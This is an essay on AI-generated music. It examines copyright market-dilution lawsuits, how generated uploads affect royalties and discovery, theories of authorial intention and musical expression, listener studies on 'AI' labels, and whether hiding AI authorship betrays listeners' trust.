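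Suno can clearly produce songs, but whether they compete with other music depends on the kind of music. A generated piano piece could replace another piano piece on a playlist for studying, but fans of a particular singer probably won't accept a substitute. The most difficult requirement for musicians is the comparison with a world without copying. Suno and Udio have both made licensing deals with major labels. If a system trained only on licensed recordings produces just as many songs, then unlicensed copying isn't the reason the market is flooded. Some musicians would earn money from the licences, but there would be just as many generated songs on the market.

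The theory has since reached music through a lawsuit by three music publishers, Universal, Concord and ABKCO, against Anthropic for training its chatbot Claude on their song lyrics. Trade bodies that support the publishers argue that AI training "floods the market with songs" that divert royalties from the works the developers copied, as Complete Music Update (2026) reports. Anthropic replies that fair use is about "substitution, not competition", and that no lyric from Claude replaces any particular lyric in the training data. It also quotes Universal's March 2026 statement to investors that it saw "no indication that AI royalty dilution is a material issue" for its revenue, according to Complete Music Update's *Universal Music has shot itself in the foot over AI fair use* (2026). The statement is embarrassing for Universal, but the revenue of the world's largest music company is a poor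 guide to how dilution affects songwriters who have no hits yet.

Two law professors, Rebecca Tushnet of Harvard and Edward Lee of Santa Clara, object that the publishers are in effect claiming rights over whole genres. They say copyright law favours competition from new works that copy nothing protected. Complete Music Update's *Anthropic's supporters tell court "novel" fair use arguments* (2026) reports their filing alongside one from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. The foundation recalls that film studios predicted that home video recorders would ruin them, lost in the Supreme Court, and then made a fortune from video rentals. Authors Alliance adds that public libraries also reduce sales, and that "diminish the market" has never been the test for fair use.

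Defenders of the theory, such as the Authors Guild, an organisation of American writers, argue that flooding a market weakens the incentive to create that copyright exists to protect. Tushnet and Lee are surely right that a new songwriter is free to compete with everyone in her genre, but she doesn't have to copy their catalogues into a dataset first. The disagreement is over whether a company that did make copies can defend itself on the grounds that what it sells is new.

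No appeals court has settled this. Chhabria ruled for Meta, so his remarks on dilution were dicta, comments that don't bind other judges, as the National Law Review notes. The authors suing Meta asked him in June 2026 for permission to appeal, according to MediaPost's *Authors Seek To Appeal Pro-Meta Ruling Over AI Training* (2026). In September a federal appeals court ruled against Ross Intelligence, a start-up that had trained a legal research tool on material from its rival Westlaw. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), writing for the court in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, called the case "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Ross had wanted to compete directly with Westlaw, so we can learn little from the ruling about songs that compete only in a general way.

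In October, the judge in the music publishers' case seemed open to the idea that "mash-up" lyrics from Claude might be fair use, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. At another hearing, on 30 October, she called Anthropic's arguments "slippery", according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*.

All these cases are about sales and permission. Nobody in them argues that a songwriter becomes less of an author when her sales fall, so a ruling for the publishers wouldn't show that authorship itself is being diluted.

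### Uploads, plays and money

Upload figures and listening figures measure different kinds of crowding. Suppose a streaming service has $1,000 to pay out for 1,000 plays, all of human-made songs, so each play earns $1. If people then upload ten thousand generated tracks and nobody plays them, human musicians still get the full $1,000.

Now suppose that listeners also play generated tracks ten times, on top of the original 1,000 plays. Each play then earns about 99 cents ($1,000 ÷ 1,010), and human musicians get about $990. They lose about $10 even though people listen to them as much as before. With a fixed pot, their loss depends on the generated share of plays, which is still tiny, and not on the generated share of uploads.

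Fraud is the exception, because a large supply of tracks makes it easier. Someone who spreads fake plays over many songs can keep any one of them from standing out. Venable's *Fraud and the Collapse of Scarcity* (2026) describes a North Carolina musician who pleaded guilty to collecting over $8 million in royalties with hundreds of thousands of generated songs and bots that played them billions of times. Other musicians paid from the same royalty pool lost money to songs that hardly anyone had heard.

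Generated uploads matter most to musicians who are trying to get noticed. Suppose a playlist editor samples 100 new tracks a day at random. If half are generated, she hears 50 by people instead of 100, and a new band's chance of reaching her halves unless the service filters out generated tracks first. Stars don't depend on being found this way. The upload figures therefore support Chhabria's worry about the next Agatha Christie, while the listening figures suggest that established musicians have lost very little so far.

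Neither figure shows that people are making less music. If people make 100 songs a day and 100 generated songs a day are added, the human share halves even though people make as many songs as before.

### Whether scarcity makes human authorship more valuable

Some people expect crowding to help human musicians. Venable argues that AI makes the ability to produce a track less scarce, and makes credibility, attention and "genuine human connection" scarcer. Authors Alliance makes a similar point about chess, where professional players still attract millions of followers even though a computer beat the world champion in 1997.

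The chess comparison works well for concerts, where the audience can see who is playing, but less well for recordings. Suppose a listener would pay $10 for an album that people made and $4 for a generated one. If half of all unfamiliar albums are generated and she can't tell which, an unfamiliar album is worth $7 to her on average. That is $3 more than she would pay for an album she knew was generated, and $3 less than for one she knew people had made. The economist George Akerlof made the same argument in 1970 about used cars with hidden faults. She would still pay the full $10 for an album by a singer she has seen on stage.

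So scarcity should favour musicians who can show that they made their music, most of whom are already established. The size of any premium is unknown, since Venable's article gives no figures for it.

The article also suggests letting anyone upload music without giving every upload the same access to recommendations and royalties. This would preserve most of what Bustos values about the tools and reduce the crowding. But services would have to sort tracks accurately, and a mistake could deprive a real newcomer of their audience.

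### Weaker signal

An artist's name on a record used to be fairly good evidence that somebody had sung or played on it. It is weaker evidence now, because generated tracks carry the same kind of names, often with no indication of how they were made. Many listeners have saved such tracks without realising they were generated.

How much weaker a name has become as evidence of a human performer depends on where a listener comes across it. If half of new uploads are generated, a name picked at random from today's uploads has an even chance of belonging to a human performer. If 1 percent of plays go to generated music, a name that comes up in ordinary listening still belongs to a human performer about 99 times in 100. The name of a singer who has toured for twenty years is as strong evidence as it ever was.

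Listeners who rely on clues to spot AI-generated acts will sometimes suspect human musicians. Suppose 90% of new generated acts and 30% of new human acts have never announced a concert. Among 50 acts of each kind, 45 generated acts and 15 human ones would have no announced concerts. A listener who dismissed all 60 as AI would be wrong about the 15 human acts, a quarter of the total.

Artists' names were never very reliable. The Archies, who topped the American charts with "Sugar, Sugar" in 1969, were cartoon characters, and session singers recorded the vocals. A name like that misled people about who made the music, but they were still right to believe that someone had. A fan who learned the truth could admire Ron Dante, who sang the lead, while a fan of a wholly generated singer has no human singer to admire instead.

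Better credits could repair most of this damage. If A's song carried the words "music generated with Suno", the name above them would mislead few people. But the credit wouldn't explain why the chorus changes key, so it wouldn't reduce the problem of missing responsibility.

### Which of the five bear on trust

Trusting someone, unlike merely expecting something, involves relying on them to keep a commitment. A listener who learns that a song has eleven writers has no reason to feel let down, because none of them promised to work alone. Division therefore doesn't threaten trust. Crowding doesn't threaten it directly either, because although a musician may resent a service whose catalogue fills up with generated tracks, no artist has broken a commitment to a listener. But crowding does make it more likely that a new artist name has no performer behind it.

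A lower threshold matters only when listeners don't know about it. If A says openly that the song took one line of typing, people may think less of the song, but A hasn't deceived them. The weaker signal directly affects trust, because listeners who can't tell whether a singer exists may trust an invented singer or withhold trust from a real one. Missing responsibility could matter even if every credit were accurate, but only to listeners who want somebody to have meant what they hear.

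## Whether music needs someone who meant it

A songwriter who slows the last line so that the audience will hear it as a goodbye has a communicative intention, meaning that she aims to express something to her listeners and wants them to recognise that aim. A neighbour whose piano practice happens to make you sad has no such intention. A had none for the last line either, because A typed one sentence and never thought about how the song would end. Whether A's listeners miss out on anything depends on what they could have shared with a maker who had thought about the ending.

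### What a maker and a listener could share

When Detweiler and colleagues worried in 2022 that people would lose trust in a shared intention behind music, they didn't define one. There are at least three candidates, each more demanding than the last:

- Recognition: the listener works out what the maker meant.
- Common ground: maker and listener associate the same sounds with the same meanings, and the maker counts on this.
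- Joint activity: maker and listener do something together, such as worshipping, protesting or dancing.

Listeners can recognise what a composer intended without hearing it in the music or sharing it. A musicologist can learn from a book that a composer wrote a piece for mourners, even if it doesn't sound mournful to her. She can also recognise that the writer of a marching song wanted to stir up hatred, and reject that aim.

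Listeners who share common ground with a musician don't need a written guide to the music. *Is there a “mind” behind the music?* (Wu and Holmes, 2026) reviews research on the stories people imagine while listening to instrumental music. Strong contrasts and repetition, for example, tend to suggest a chase. Americans imagine more engaging stories to Western classical music than to Chinese music, and their stories for a given piece resemble other Americans' stories more than Chinese listeners' stories. A generator trained on Western recordings can reproduce these associations, so Americans should be able to recognize a chase in generated music too. They share the associations with one another and with the musicians in the training data, but not with a maker who was relying on listeners to have them.

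For joint activity, the most useful account comes from Michael Bratman, in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*. His main example is a trip to Boston, but he also mentions duets. Two people share an intention to sing a duet, on his account, if:

1. Each intends that they sing it together.
2. Each intends this to happen partly because the other intends it too, and not by force or trickery.
3. Each intends their detailed plans to fit together, and intends to respond to what the other does.
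4. Each will keep this intention as long as the other does, but not if the other drops it.
5. All of this is out in the open between them.

One singer may be singing for money and the other for the glory of God, so a shared intention is easier to find than a shared purpose.

Even so, someone who plays a record at home doesn't meet these conditions. The singer can't respond to her, may have finished the recording decades ago, and won't stop if she stops listening. Their relationship is more like one described in *Modest Sociality and the Distinctiveness of Intention* (Bratman, 2008), where a stranger walks down Fifth Avenue beside two friends, at the same pace, without walking *with* them. Bratman offers his conditions as sufficient rather than necessary, so other kinds of shared intention are possible. But it is hard to see what the singer and the listener would be doing together.

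Members of a congregation singing a hymn can easily meet the conditions for shared intention with each other, but not with the hymn writer, who may have died in the eighteenth century. This fits Christopher Small's idea of "musicking", which places the meaning of a performance in the relationships among everyone taking part. So the most demanding kind of shared intention doesn't usually involve the composer. AI could weaken it by replacing the people who sing and play together, but a congregation singing a generated hymn could share an intention just as fully.

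### Whether a song means what its maker meant

Many listeners have taken Bruce Springsteen's "Born in the U.S.A." (1984) for a patriotic celebration because of its chorus. The verses are about a Vietnam veteran who can't find work, and Springsteen has said that people misunderstood the song. Philosophers disagree about whether his view of the song affects what it means.

Wimsatt and Beardsley (1946) argue in *The Intentional Fallacy* that an author's intention is "neither available nor desirable" as a standard for judging a poem. They reason that a successful poem shows what the poet was trying to do, while a failed poet's explanation is evidence only of an intention that never made it into the poem. On this view, the verses of Springsteen's song are enough to correct the mistake, and would be enough even if a generator had produced them. They also recommend attributing the thoughts in a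 poem to a dramatic speaker rather than to the poet. The "I" who lost a dog in A's song would then be a fictional character, as he probably would be if a professional Nashville songwriter had written it.

But they do not doubt that poems have authors. They accept another critic's remark that the words of a poem "come out of a head, not out of a hat", and deny only that critics should judge a poem by what its author intended.

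Irony is a difficulty for this view. Many readers took Daniel Defoe's pamphlet *The Shortest Way with the Dissenters* for a genuine attack on the Dissenters, Protestants outside the Church of England. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Art and Interpretation* explains that the only reason to call it ironic seems to be that Defoe intended irony. Suppose B keeps a cheerful chorus because it sounds sarcastic, while A publishes an identical recording without noticing any sarcasm. If irony requires intention, only B's song is ironic. Beardsley later replied that a work can't be ironic unless an audience could understand it that way. That seems right, but it doesn't settle the case of A and B, since audiences could hear both recordings as sarcastic.

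Actual intentionalists hold that the maker's real intention matters, but they disagree about how much. In the absolute version, a work means whatever its maker intends, so Springsteen's song would be about gardening if he intended it to be. In the extreme version, the intention selects one of the meanings that the words allow, and the work is meaningless if the intention fits none of them. In the moderate version, conventions (and perhaps context) settle the meaning when the intention fails.

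A thought experiment about marks on a beach gives some support to the stricter versions. If the marks look like a poem, we stop treating them as one when we learn that they got there by accident. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this shows at most that meaning requires somebody to intend something, not that the work means exactly what that person intended. Generated lyrics are also less accidental than the marks, because the system learned from sentences that people meant. *Texts Without Authors*, a paper on AI-generated literature, contrasts generated text, which can be meaningful without anyone having intended it, with the Beatles' "I Am the Walrus" (1967), which it describes as deliberate nonsense.

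Hypothetical intentionalists look instead for the best hypothesis that a well-informed audience could form about the artist's intention. On this view, Swift's *A Modest Proposal* is a satire because readers who knew about Swift and Ireland would conclude that he wasn't recommending that the poor sell their children as food. Critics ask why anyone should keep to the hypothesis if the artist's diary proves it false. Defenders reply that the diary shows what the artist meant, which can differ from what the work means. In *Examining Hypothetical Intentionalism*, Song (2025) finds this view more plausible than actual intentionalism, though less successful at explaining what is true within a story. The view is hard to apply to A's song, because a well-informed audience would know that nobody intended most of it.

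Another version avoids this problem by having listeners imagine an author who fits the work. *Texts Without Authors* favors this version for AI-generated writing, arguing that conventions alone can't explain what a whole work is about. One of its examples is Caroline Bergvall's *Via*, which consists of the opening of Dante's *Inferno* followed by 47 English translations. The work is about translation, although no single line says so. But *Via* isn't a convincing example of an authorless work, since Bergvall collected the translations and presumably had translation in mind.

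| View | What settles the meaning | A song that nobody meant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anti-intentionalism | Conventions | Means what the same song by a person would mean |
| Absolute or extreme actual intentionalism | The maker's intention, within the words' possible meanings on the extreme version | Means nothing |
| Moderate actual intentionalism | The maker's intention if it succeeds, otherwise conventions | Has its conventional meaning |
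| Hypothetical intentionalism | The best hypothesis about the real maker | Unclear once the audience knows how it came about |
| Imagined author | What an author who fits the work would mean | Usually means what the same song by a person would mean |

The "usually" in the last row comes from an objection by Livingston. He argues that if one work results from a careful plan and an identical one from an uncontrolled process, listeners will imagine the same author for both and miss an important difference. Kendall Walton's work suggests the reply that what people know about a work's origin changes how it appears to them. For example, brushwork that would otherwise look careful may look disordered to people who read on a museum label that the painter was drunk.

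On several of these views, then, a generated song can have a meaning, but a song can have one without anyone communicating it. If a child playing with fridge magnets happens to spell GO HOME, you can read the words, but nobody has told you to leave. This difference is important to Matravers, who argues in *There's no such thing as AI art* that a painting made without intention isn't art, because art connects us to another mind. He allows that the maker might not matter when we enjoy a painting merely for its beauty.

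### Sad music without a sad person

A generated piano piece has no words to interpret, but it can still sound sad. Philosophers distinguish between expressing an emotion, which requires having it, and being expressive of one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analytic Perspectives in the Philosophy of Music* gives the example of a Saint Bernard, whose drooping face is expressive of sadness even when the dog is happy.

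A cheerful composer can write a sad lament to meet a deadline. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Music* (2007) adds that a grieving composer can try to put her grief into a piece and fail. Whether a piece is sad must therefore depend on something other than how its composer felt, so generated music can't be ruled out as sad just because no composer felt sadness.

Peter Kivy and Stephen Davies argue that music is sad because it resembles the way sad people sound or move. Kivy compares melodies to the rise and fall of a speaking voice, and notes that sad music, like sad people, tends to move slowly and downwards. He makes an exception for major and minor chords, which he explains by convention because they don't resemble anything happy or sad people do. Davies puts more weight on posture and gait, and says that music is sad in the way a weeping willow is. On either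 account, a generated piece that moves slowly and downwards is as sad as an identical piece by Chopin.

Jerrold Levinson objects that anything resembles anything else in some way, so resemblance can't explain why a funeral march is sad and a cup of coffee isn't. He thinks the march is sad because listeners readily hear it as somebody's expression of sadness. Philosophers call this imagined person in the music a persona, which here doesn't mean an artist's public image. Davies replies that many competent listeners don't imagine anyone. He also doubts that listeners could work out from the music whom to imagine, since an exchange between strings and winds might be two people fighting or one person with conflicting feelings. Levinson answers that the imagining may be unconscious, and that he doesn't need to specify how many people there are.

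Generated music can be expressive on Levinson's theory too, because the person whom listeners imagine expressing the emotion doesn't have to be the composer. It might be harder to imagine someone's grief while knowing that nobody felt it, but theatre audiences imagine Hamlet's grief even though they know he is fictional.

We can't learn about anyone's feelings from generated music alone. Jenefer Robinson thinks some Romantic music presents an emotion its composer felt, and listeners who learn that a piece is generated can no longer hear it that way. Davies also allows that music can be *about* an emotion in the right context. If you send a friend a picture of a Saint Bernard to show that you're sad, the picture refers to your sadness, even though the dog was unaware of it. Someone could use a generated piece in the same way.

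### Stories that listeners imagine

If Walton and Levinson are right, listeners might imagine less when they believe no person composed the music. Wu and Holmes tested this in two studies and preregistered their main analyses.

In Study 1, 99 American adults heard six one-minute clips by Beethoven, Mozart, Ravel, Debussy, Schoenberg and Albert Ketèlbey. The researchers used software to play the clips from digital scores so that they could pass for computer compositions. They told participants only that each clip was composed by either a computer or a human. After each clip, participants said whether they had imagined a story and answered four questions about how engaging it was. They then rated how far the music seemed to be "trying to express something", guessed who had composed it, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100.

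The researchers counted "human" guesses as positive and "computer" guesses as negative, so someone who guessed "computer" with a confidence of 40 scored −40. Most participants imagined stories for only some clips, and their scores averaged 25.4 for those clips and −16.5 for the rest. Believing that a human wrote the music may have helped people imagine a story, or imagining a story may have led them to conclude that a human wrote the music.

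In Study 2, the researchers played eight piano clips to 300 people. Human composers had written four, and a program called AIVA had generated the other four, using the human pieces as models and keeping the same tempo and key. During each clip, the screen showed either "Composer: Human" or "Composer: AI". The researchers chose these labels and varied them between participants, so the same clips appeared under both labels.

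| | Labelled "Human" | Labelled "AI" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pieces for which listeners imagined a story | 57% | 50% |
| Average engagement (1 to 6) | 3.42 | 3.23 |

These differences are unlikely to be due to chance, but they are small. Each person heard four clips under each label, so the AI label reduced the number of stories by about 0.28 per person (4 × 0.07), or one story for every three or four people. The difference in engagement, 0.19 points, is about a sixth of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how much ratings vary.

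The link between belief and engagement looked much stronger in Study 1, where going from complete confidence that a computer made the music to complete confidence that a human did corresponded to a rise of about 1.4 points in engagement. The effect in Study 2 may have been smaller because some participants didn't believe the labels. But imagining a story may also have influenced people's guesses in Study 1, which would have made the link look stronger than the effect of belief alone.

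Study 2 found no detectable difference between music actually composed by a human and music actually composed by AIVA, but with only four pieces of each kind, the researchers could have missed a modest one. They also can't be sure the label would have the same effect on other music. The Ravel clip didn't follow the trend on either measure, and the Beethoven clip didn't follow it for engagement.

Wu and Holmes suggest that the AI label works by making people doubt that anyone was trying to communicate. Participants saw less communicative intention in clips labelled "AI". In Study 1, their guesses about the composer no longer predicted whether they imagined a story once the researchers controlled for perceived communicative intention. However, these analyses were exploratory, and participants rated intention only after reporting on their stories. Someone who had imagined a vivid shipwreck could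 then have concluded that the music was meant to express something. In Study 2, impressions such as enjoyment and intensity also predicted the stories, so the label may have worked partly by making the music less enjoyable.

The researchers also ran two earlier experiments that used detailed accounts of how a piece was made instead of short labels. The results pointed in the same direction, but most were not statistically significant, and Wu and Holmes consider the experiments too small to be conclusive.

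People imagined stories for half of the pieces labelled "AI", so Wu and Holmes go too far when they describe listening to music that one attributes to AI as "an impoverished listening experience, devoid of the mental narratives" that a composer's choices guide. An exploratory analysis also found that what happened in the stories didn't depend on who people thought the composer was. Listeners who imagine a chase, for example, seem to do so whether they attribute the piece to a person or to AI, as one would expect if they get the chase from associations they share with one another.

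*Perception of AI-Generated Music* also bears on this. *Perception of AI-Generated Music* (2025) cites an experiment by Demmer and colleagues in which people attributed emotions and intentions to AI-generated artworks whether they believed the maker was a human or an AI. Listeners who know there is no composer may therefore still hear intention in the music, though perhaps less of it. (Whether they like the music less is a separate matter.)

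### Wind chimes, a lullaby, a protest song and music for studying

A slow run of falling notes on wind chimes can sound wistful, as Kivy and Davies would expect, although nobody chose the tune. Listeners don't feel cheated, because they never thought someone was playing.

Whether the chimes make music is less clear. Levinson defines music as sounds that a person organises in time to enrich experience through active engagement, such as listening or dancing. The wind organises the chimes' notes in time, and A didn't organise the sounds of the dog song either, so neither clearly qualifies. Andrew Kania requires only that someone intentionally produce or organise an event for people to hear, with features such as pitch or rhythm. A did that, and perhaps whoever hung up the chimes did too. Kania's definition seems better, since it would be strange to tell someone humming A's song that she isn't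 humming music.

A lullaby is different because a parent sings it. Suppose a father generates one, learns it and sings it to his daughter every night. He chooses how softly to sing, slows down as her eyes close, and leaves out the last verse if she is already asleep. He means to comfort her, and she can recognise this long before she understands the words. He doesn't have to mean the words, just as parents who sing "Rock-a-bye Baby" don't want the cradle to fall. Once she is old enough to ask for the song and join in, they can share an intention in Bratman's sense. Families have long done this with anonymous lullabies, and it is hard to see what his daughter loses because this one came from Suno. She would lose a great deal if he left a speaker playing the recording in her room instead, but the same would be true of a recording of Brahms.

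With a protest song, it matters more who is behind the words. Suppose tenants facing eviction generate a song about their landlord and sing it together outside his office. They mean every word, just as civil rights marchers meant "We Shall Overcome" without having written it, and the landlord would be wrong to dismiss the song as a computer's opinion.

Suppose somebody with no interest in housing uploads the same song under an invented singer's name, and one verse begins "They put my mother's bed out in the rain". The words still mean what they meant outside the office, and Wimsatt and Beardsley would attribute them to a dramatic speaker. But people also listen to protest songs to find out what others are angry about, and here nobody is angry. Songwriters do write about wrongs they haven't suffered. Bob Dylan didn't witness the killing he describes in "The Lonesome Death of Hattie Carroll"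 (1964), but he was protesting against it, whereas the uploader isn't protesting against anything.

Background music for studying loses the least when nobody meant anything by it. A student who wants to cover traffic noise doesn't need a message from anyone, and a singer with something urgent to say would distract her. People who compose such music intend it to have an effect, but that intention isn't communicative, because the music works just as well if she never notices the intention. Levinson's definition excludes Muzak, the background music of shops and lifts, because its purpose is to produce a mood rather than to enrich experience. Kania objects that Muzak may be bad music but is still music. Either way, people use background music without looking for a message in it, whoever made it.

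### Whether a prompter or a listener can supply the intention

The father and the tenants didn't compose their songs, but they mean something by singing them. A doesn't sing, but a person can mean something by words without writing or singing them. Someone who sends a widow a printed sympathy card offers real sympathy, though a stranger wrote the verse. If A's dog has died, and A shares the song with a friend who knew the dog, A can mean it in the same way.

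A can communicate a feeling by adopting a song. A listens to the finished song, decides that it expresses what A feels, and sends it for that reason. This doesn't make A the song's author, just as sending a card doesn't make someone the author of its verse.

This means A intended something by the song as a whole, but not by its details. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes between global meaning, the point of an entire work, and local meaning, what a particular part conveys. A can mean "I miss him" by the whole song without meaning anything by the change of key in the last chorus. A friend who hears acceptance in the key change may have understood something about the song, but not about A. B can mean more of the details, because B wrote the words and kept the cheerful chorus for its sarcasm.

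A's prompt also expresses what Levinson calls a categorial intention, which is about what kind of work it is. Hypothetical intentionalists distinguish this from a semantic intention, which is about what the work means. By asking for a sad country song, A gives listeners a reason to compare it with other country songs rather than hear its plain rhymes as failed modern poetry. But a record shop gives listeners much the same guidance when it files an album under "country", even though the shop doesn't mean anything by the songs.

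*Texts Without Authors* reaches a similar view of people who publish AI-generated writing. It compares them to someone who finds rocks that the wind has arranged into a verse of Shakespeare, photographs them and presents the photograph as a text. The photographer acts as a curator, because she makes the words available for interpretation but only noticed their meaning. This comparison fits A well if A only uploads the song. If A sends it to a grieving friend, A also uses the song to say something, which the comparison leaves out.

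Listeners can also imagine a person in the music, find a meaning that nobody put there, or dance to it with friends and share an intention with them. But they can't supply a communicative intention on the maker's behalf, because communication requires someone who wants to be understood. If a woman hears A's song by chance and feels that somebody finally understands how she misses her dog, her comfort may be real, but she is mistaken about being understood unless A or someone else meant the song that way.

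Some generated tracks have nobody behind them who meant anything by them. A person who generates ten thousand songs for royalties and uploads them without playing any can't mean anything by a particular song. If a listener later finds one about a dog and sends it to a friend whose dog has died, the message the friend receives comes from the listener.

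## What listeners trust musicians to do, and when hidden authorship betrays it

The bulk uploader who never plays his ten thousand songs hasn't told listeners anything, so whether he has wronged them depends on what they could fairly expect of him. Some fans who find out that a favourite singer doesn't exist feel betrayed rather than just disappointed, which implies that somebody owed them something.

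### Relying on someone and trusting them

*Trust and Sincerity in Art* (Nguyen, 2021) distinguishes reliance, which is counting on something to happen, from trust, which makes people ready to blame someone who lets them down. In Nguyen's example, people rely on a shelf to hold their books. If it collapses, they may be disappointed, but they don't feel betrayed by the shelf. If Ikea had implied that the shelf would take the weight, though, they could reasonably blame Ikea.

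Listeners can trust musicians who feel no goodwill towards them. The philosopher Annette Baier argued in 1986 that trusting someone means relying on their goodwill, but Onora O'Neill pointed out that a patient can trust a doctor who finds her irritating, because the doctor has taken an oath to care for patients. Similarly, Nguyen trusts Kanye West to care about his music without supposing that West cares about a listener's needs.

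Nguyen therefore prefers Katherine Hawley's account, which replaces goodwill with commitment. On this account, both trusting and distrusting someone to do something involve believing that they have a commitment to do it. We trust them if we also rely on them to keep it, and distrust them if we don't. Neither attitude makes sense if there is no commitment. Someone who cooks dinner most nights out of kindness may not want their spouse to *trust* them to do it, because they want to be free to stop without blame.

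Betrayal requires a commitment, but the commitment can be implicit, and people can acquire one just by taking on a role, such as museum curator. If a man times his departure from work by a colleague who always leaves at five, and one day she stays late, he has no right to feel betrayed. Similarly, fans' anger doesn't prove that a musician wronged them, since they may have relied on something nobody had committed to.

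### Competence, sincerity and steadfastness

Nguyen describes three things that people trust artists to do:

- Competence: to make good work. An artist breaks this trust by making bad work.
- Sincerity: to act for aesthetic reasons, meaning reasons to do with what is good in the work. An artist breaks this trust by selling out, even if the result is popular.
- Steadfastness: to stay true to a particular style or sensibility. A bluegrass player who takes up drum machines may break this trust while being perfectly sincere.

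Nguyen suggests using a test from Dominic Lopes, which says that someone acted for aesthetic reasons if they would have acted differently had they judged the aesthetic value differently. A painter who puts a line where it looks best passes, because she would have moved it if she thought it looked better elsewhere. She fails if she puts it there only because pictures like that sell on eBay. Someone who wants money can still pass. Miles Davis could record a tune from a Disney film to reach more people and still play it the way he thought it should go.

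B, who generates eighty versions of a song and discards seventy-nine by ear, passes this test, because B would have released version 31 if B had thought it was better. The bulk uploader fails, because he would have uploaded his tracks however ugly they were. He would still fail if he listened to every track only to guess which would get the most plays. A, who publishes the first result, passes if A listened to it and would have held back a bad one. But A only decided whether to accept or reject a finished song, so there is little for A to be sincere about.

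The bulk uploader can't improve his position by having software pick the best tracks. Nguyen distinguishes strong sincerity, which requires artists to grasp the value of the work for themselves, from weak sincerity, which lets them rely on someone else's judgment. A curator with no feeling for Rococo art can be weakly sincere by asking Rococo experts what to hang, and orchestral players are weakly sincere when they follow a conductor. But Nguyen thinks weak sincerity usually depends on somebody else's strong sincerity, and a program that ranks tracks by predicted plays has no such person behind it.

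Nguyen gives two reasons for wanting sincerity from artists as well as competence. Artists who only had to succeed would have good reason to repeat what already works, whereas sincere artists take risks. Sincerity also lets people discover that they share a taste. If a listener loves an odd change of tempo, and the musician put it there out of the same love, they have found something in common without either of them arranging it. If the musician had chosen it because market research showed that listeners like it, the listener would learn nothing about the musician from the match.

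Listeners can still get this second benefit when a musician uses a generator. If B kept a strange pause because B loved it, a listener who also loves it shares a taste with B, though neither of them composed it. The bulk uploader's listeners can share a taste with one another but not with the uploader.

However, sincerity in this sense is different from honesty. B could be sincere about the music, choosing every version with great care, and then falsely tell an interviewer that B had sung the song and played the guitar. The bulk uploader could label all ten thousand tracks accurately without being sincere about the music.

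### How trust affects listening

Abrahams and Kemp (2021), in *Trust and the Appreciation of Art*, think that Nguyen overemphasizes sincerity. It may suit a poet or a solo musician, they argue, but a film or a building often has nobody whose sincerity is in question. They also argue that audiences are more worldly than Nguyen suggests, and don't mind that a painter's workshop produced an altarpiece for money. Abrahams and Kemp put more weight on clarity, meaning that audiences can find in the work what its makers intended them to find.

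They also distinguish between two kinds of trust. Audiences can trust an artist's competence, meaning they assume that whatever is in the work is there because it should be. Audiences can also trust an artist's character, which concerns what the artist was trying to do. A viewer needs trust in competence to decide whether a microphone dangling into a film shot is a mistake, and trust in character to decide whether a crude joke is satire.

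Their musical example is a jazz solo. Sonny Rollins opens with a simple phrase, and a listener who knows his reputation listens closely, expecting him to build something from it. If a mediocre player opens with the same phrase, the listener has no reason to make that effort. Trust affects how closely people listen, and therefore what they hear.

A generated ballad can exploit this. If a singer's voice cracks on one word, listeners who trust her may replay the line and wonder why she left the crack in. If A's song contains the same crack and A never noticed it, there is no such reason to discover. A listener who believed in the singer has wasted some attention, even if the song is pleasant. Abrahams and Kemp would not always consider this serious, because they accept that someone fooled by an artist may be merely amused, and that betraying an audience's trust can even improve a work.

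### Whether releasing a song implies that a person made it

People who object to hidden AI use rarely set out their reasoning in full, but it seems to go like this:

1. Anyone who releases a song under an artist's name takes on a commitment to listeners that a person made it.
2. Listeners rely on this commitment.
3. Someone who releases a generated song and hides how it was made breaks the commitment.
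4. To break a commitment that people rely on is to betray them.
5. So hidden AI use betrays listeners.

Most of the dispute is about the first step. A sceptic can say that listeners merely assumed a person had made the song, because until recently nearly all songs were made that way. On this view, musicians never promised to keep making them that way, just as the colleague never promised to leave at five. Bakers who switched from kneading by hand to using mixing machines didn't betray anyone by not announcing the change.

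One reply is that roles carry commitments nobody needs to state. Nguyen suggests finding them by imagining how someone might break them. A newspaper's restaurant critic never promises readers not to take bribes, but they would be right to feel betrayed if she took one. The example shows that a commitment can exist without a promise, but not that musicians have a similar one. Readers need the critic to be independent in order to use her reviews, whereas many people can use a song without knowing anything about its maker.

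Concealment is better evidence of what listeners care about. An uploader who invents a singer and gives her a hometown presumably knows that listeners care whether she exists. But people also hide things to escape prejudice. Mary Ann Evans published as George Eliot partly to keep critics from dismissing her novels as a woman's work, and few readers would now say she betrayed them. A prompter could argue that listeners would dismiss a good song if they knew how it was made. That might justify not disclosing the method, but it wouldn't justify inventing a singer, since Evans had at least written the novels.

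The first step therefore seems false as a general rule but true of many particular releases. Whether it holds for a given release depends on what the artist has told people, in words or pictures, and on what listeners to that kind of music usually take a release to mean. Crediting a named vocalist claims that a person sang, whereas uploading a piano piece called "Calm Focus 12" under a made-up name commits the uploader to very little.

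### How the commitment varies by genre

Nguyen suspects that most pop listeners care more about competence than sincerity, that avant-garde audiences do the opposite, and that traditional communities value steadfastness. When Nguyen points out that record companies stage-managed much 1970s R&B for profit, people tend to answer, "Yeah, but it's good." These are a philosopher's impressions rather than survey results, but the customs of different genres do suggest different commitments about who does what:

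| Kind of music | What a release usually implies | What would break the commitment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Singer-songwriter | The named person wrote and sang the song | A generated voice, or lyrics about an invented life |
| Mainstream pop and country | The named person sang it, though others may have written it | A generated lead vocal |
| Hip-hop | The rapper wrote the verses | A hidden ghostwriter, human or AI |
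| Classical recordings | The named musician played the notes, with some editing | Someone else's playing, or a generated performance |
| Club music | The producer made the track, perhaps with an uncredited singer | A wholly generated track |
| Vocaloid | A person wrote and arranged the song for a synthetic voice | A generated tune or arrangement |
| Music for studying | It suits its purpose | Very little |

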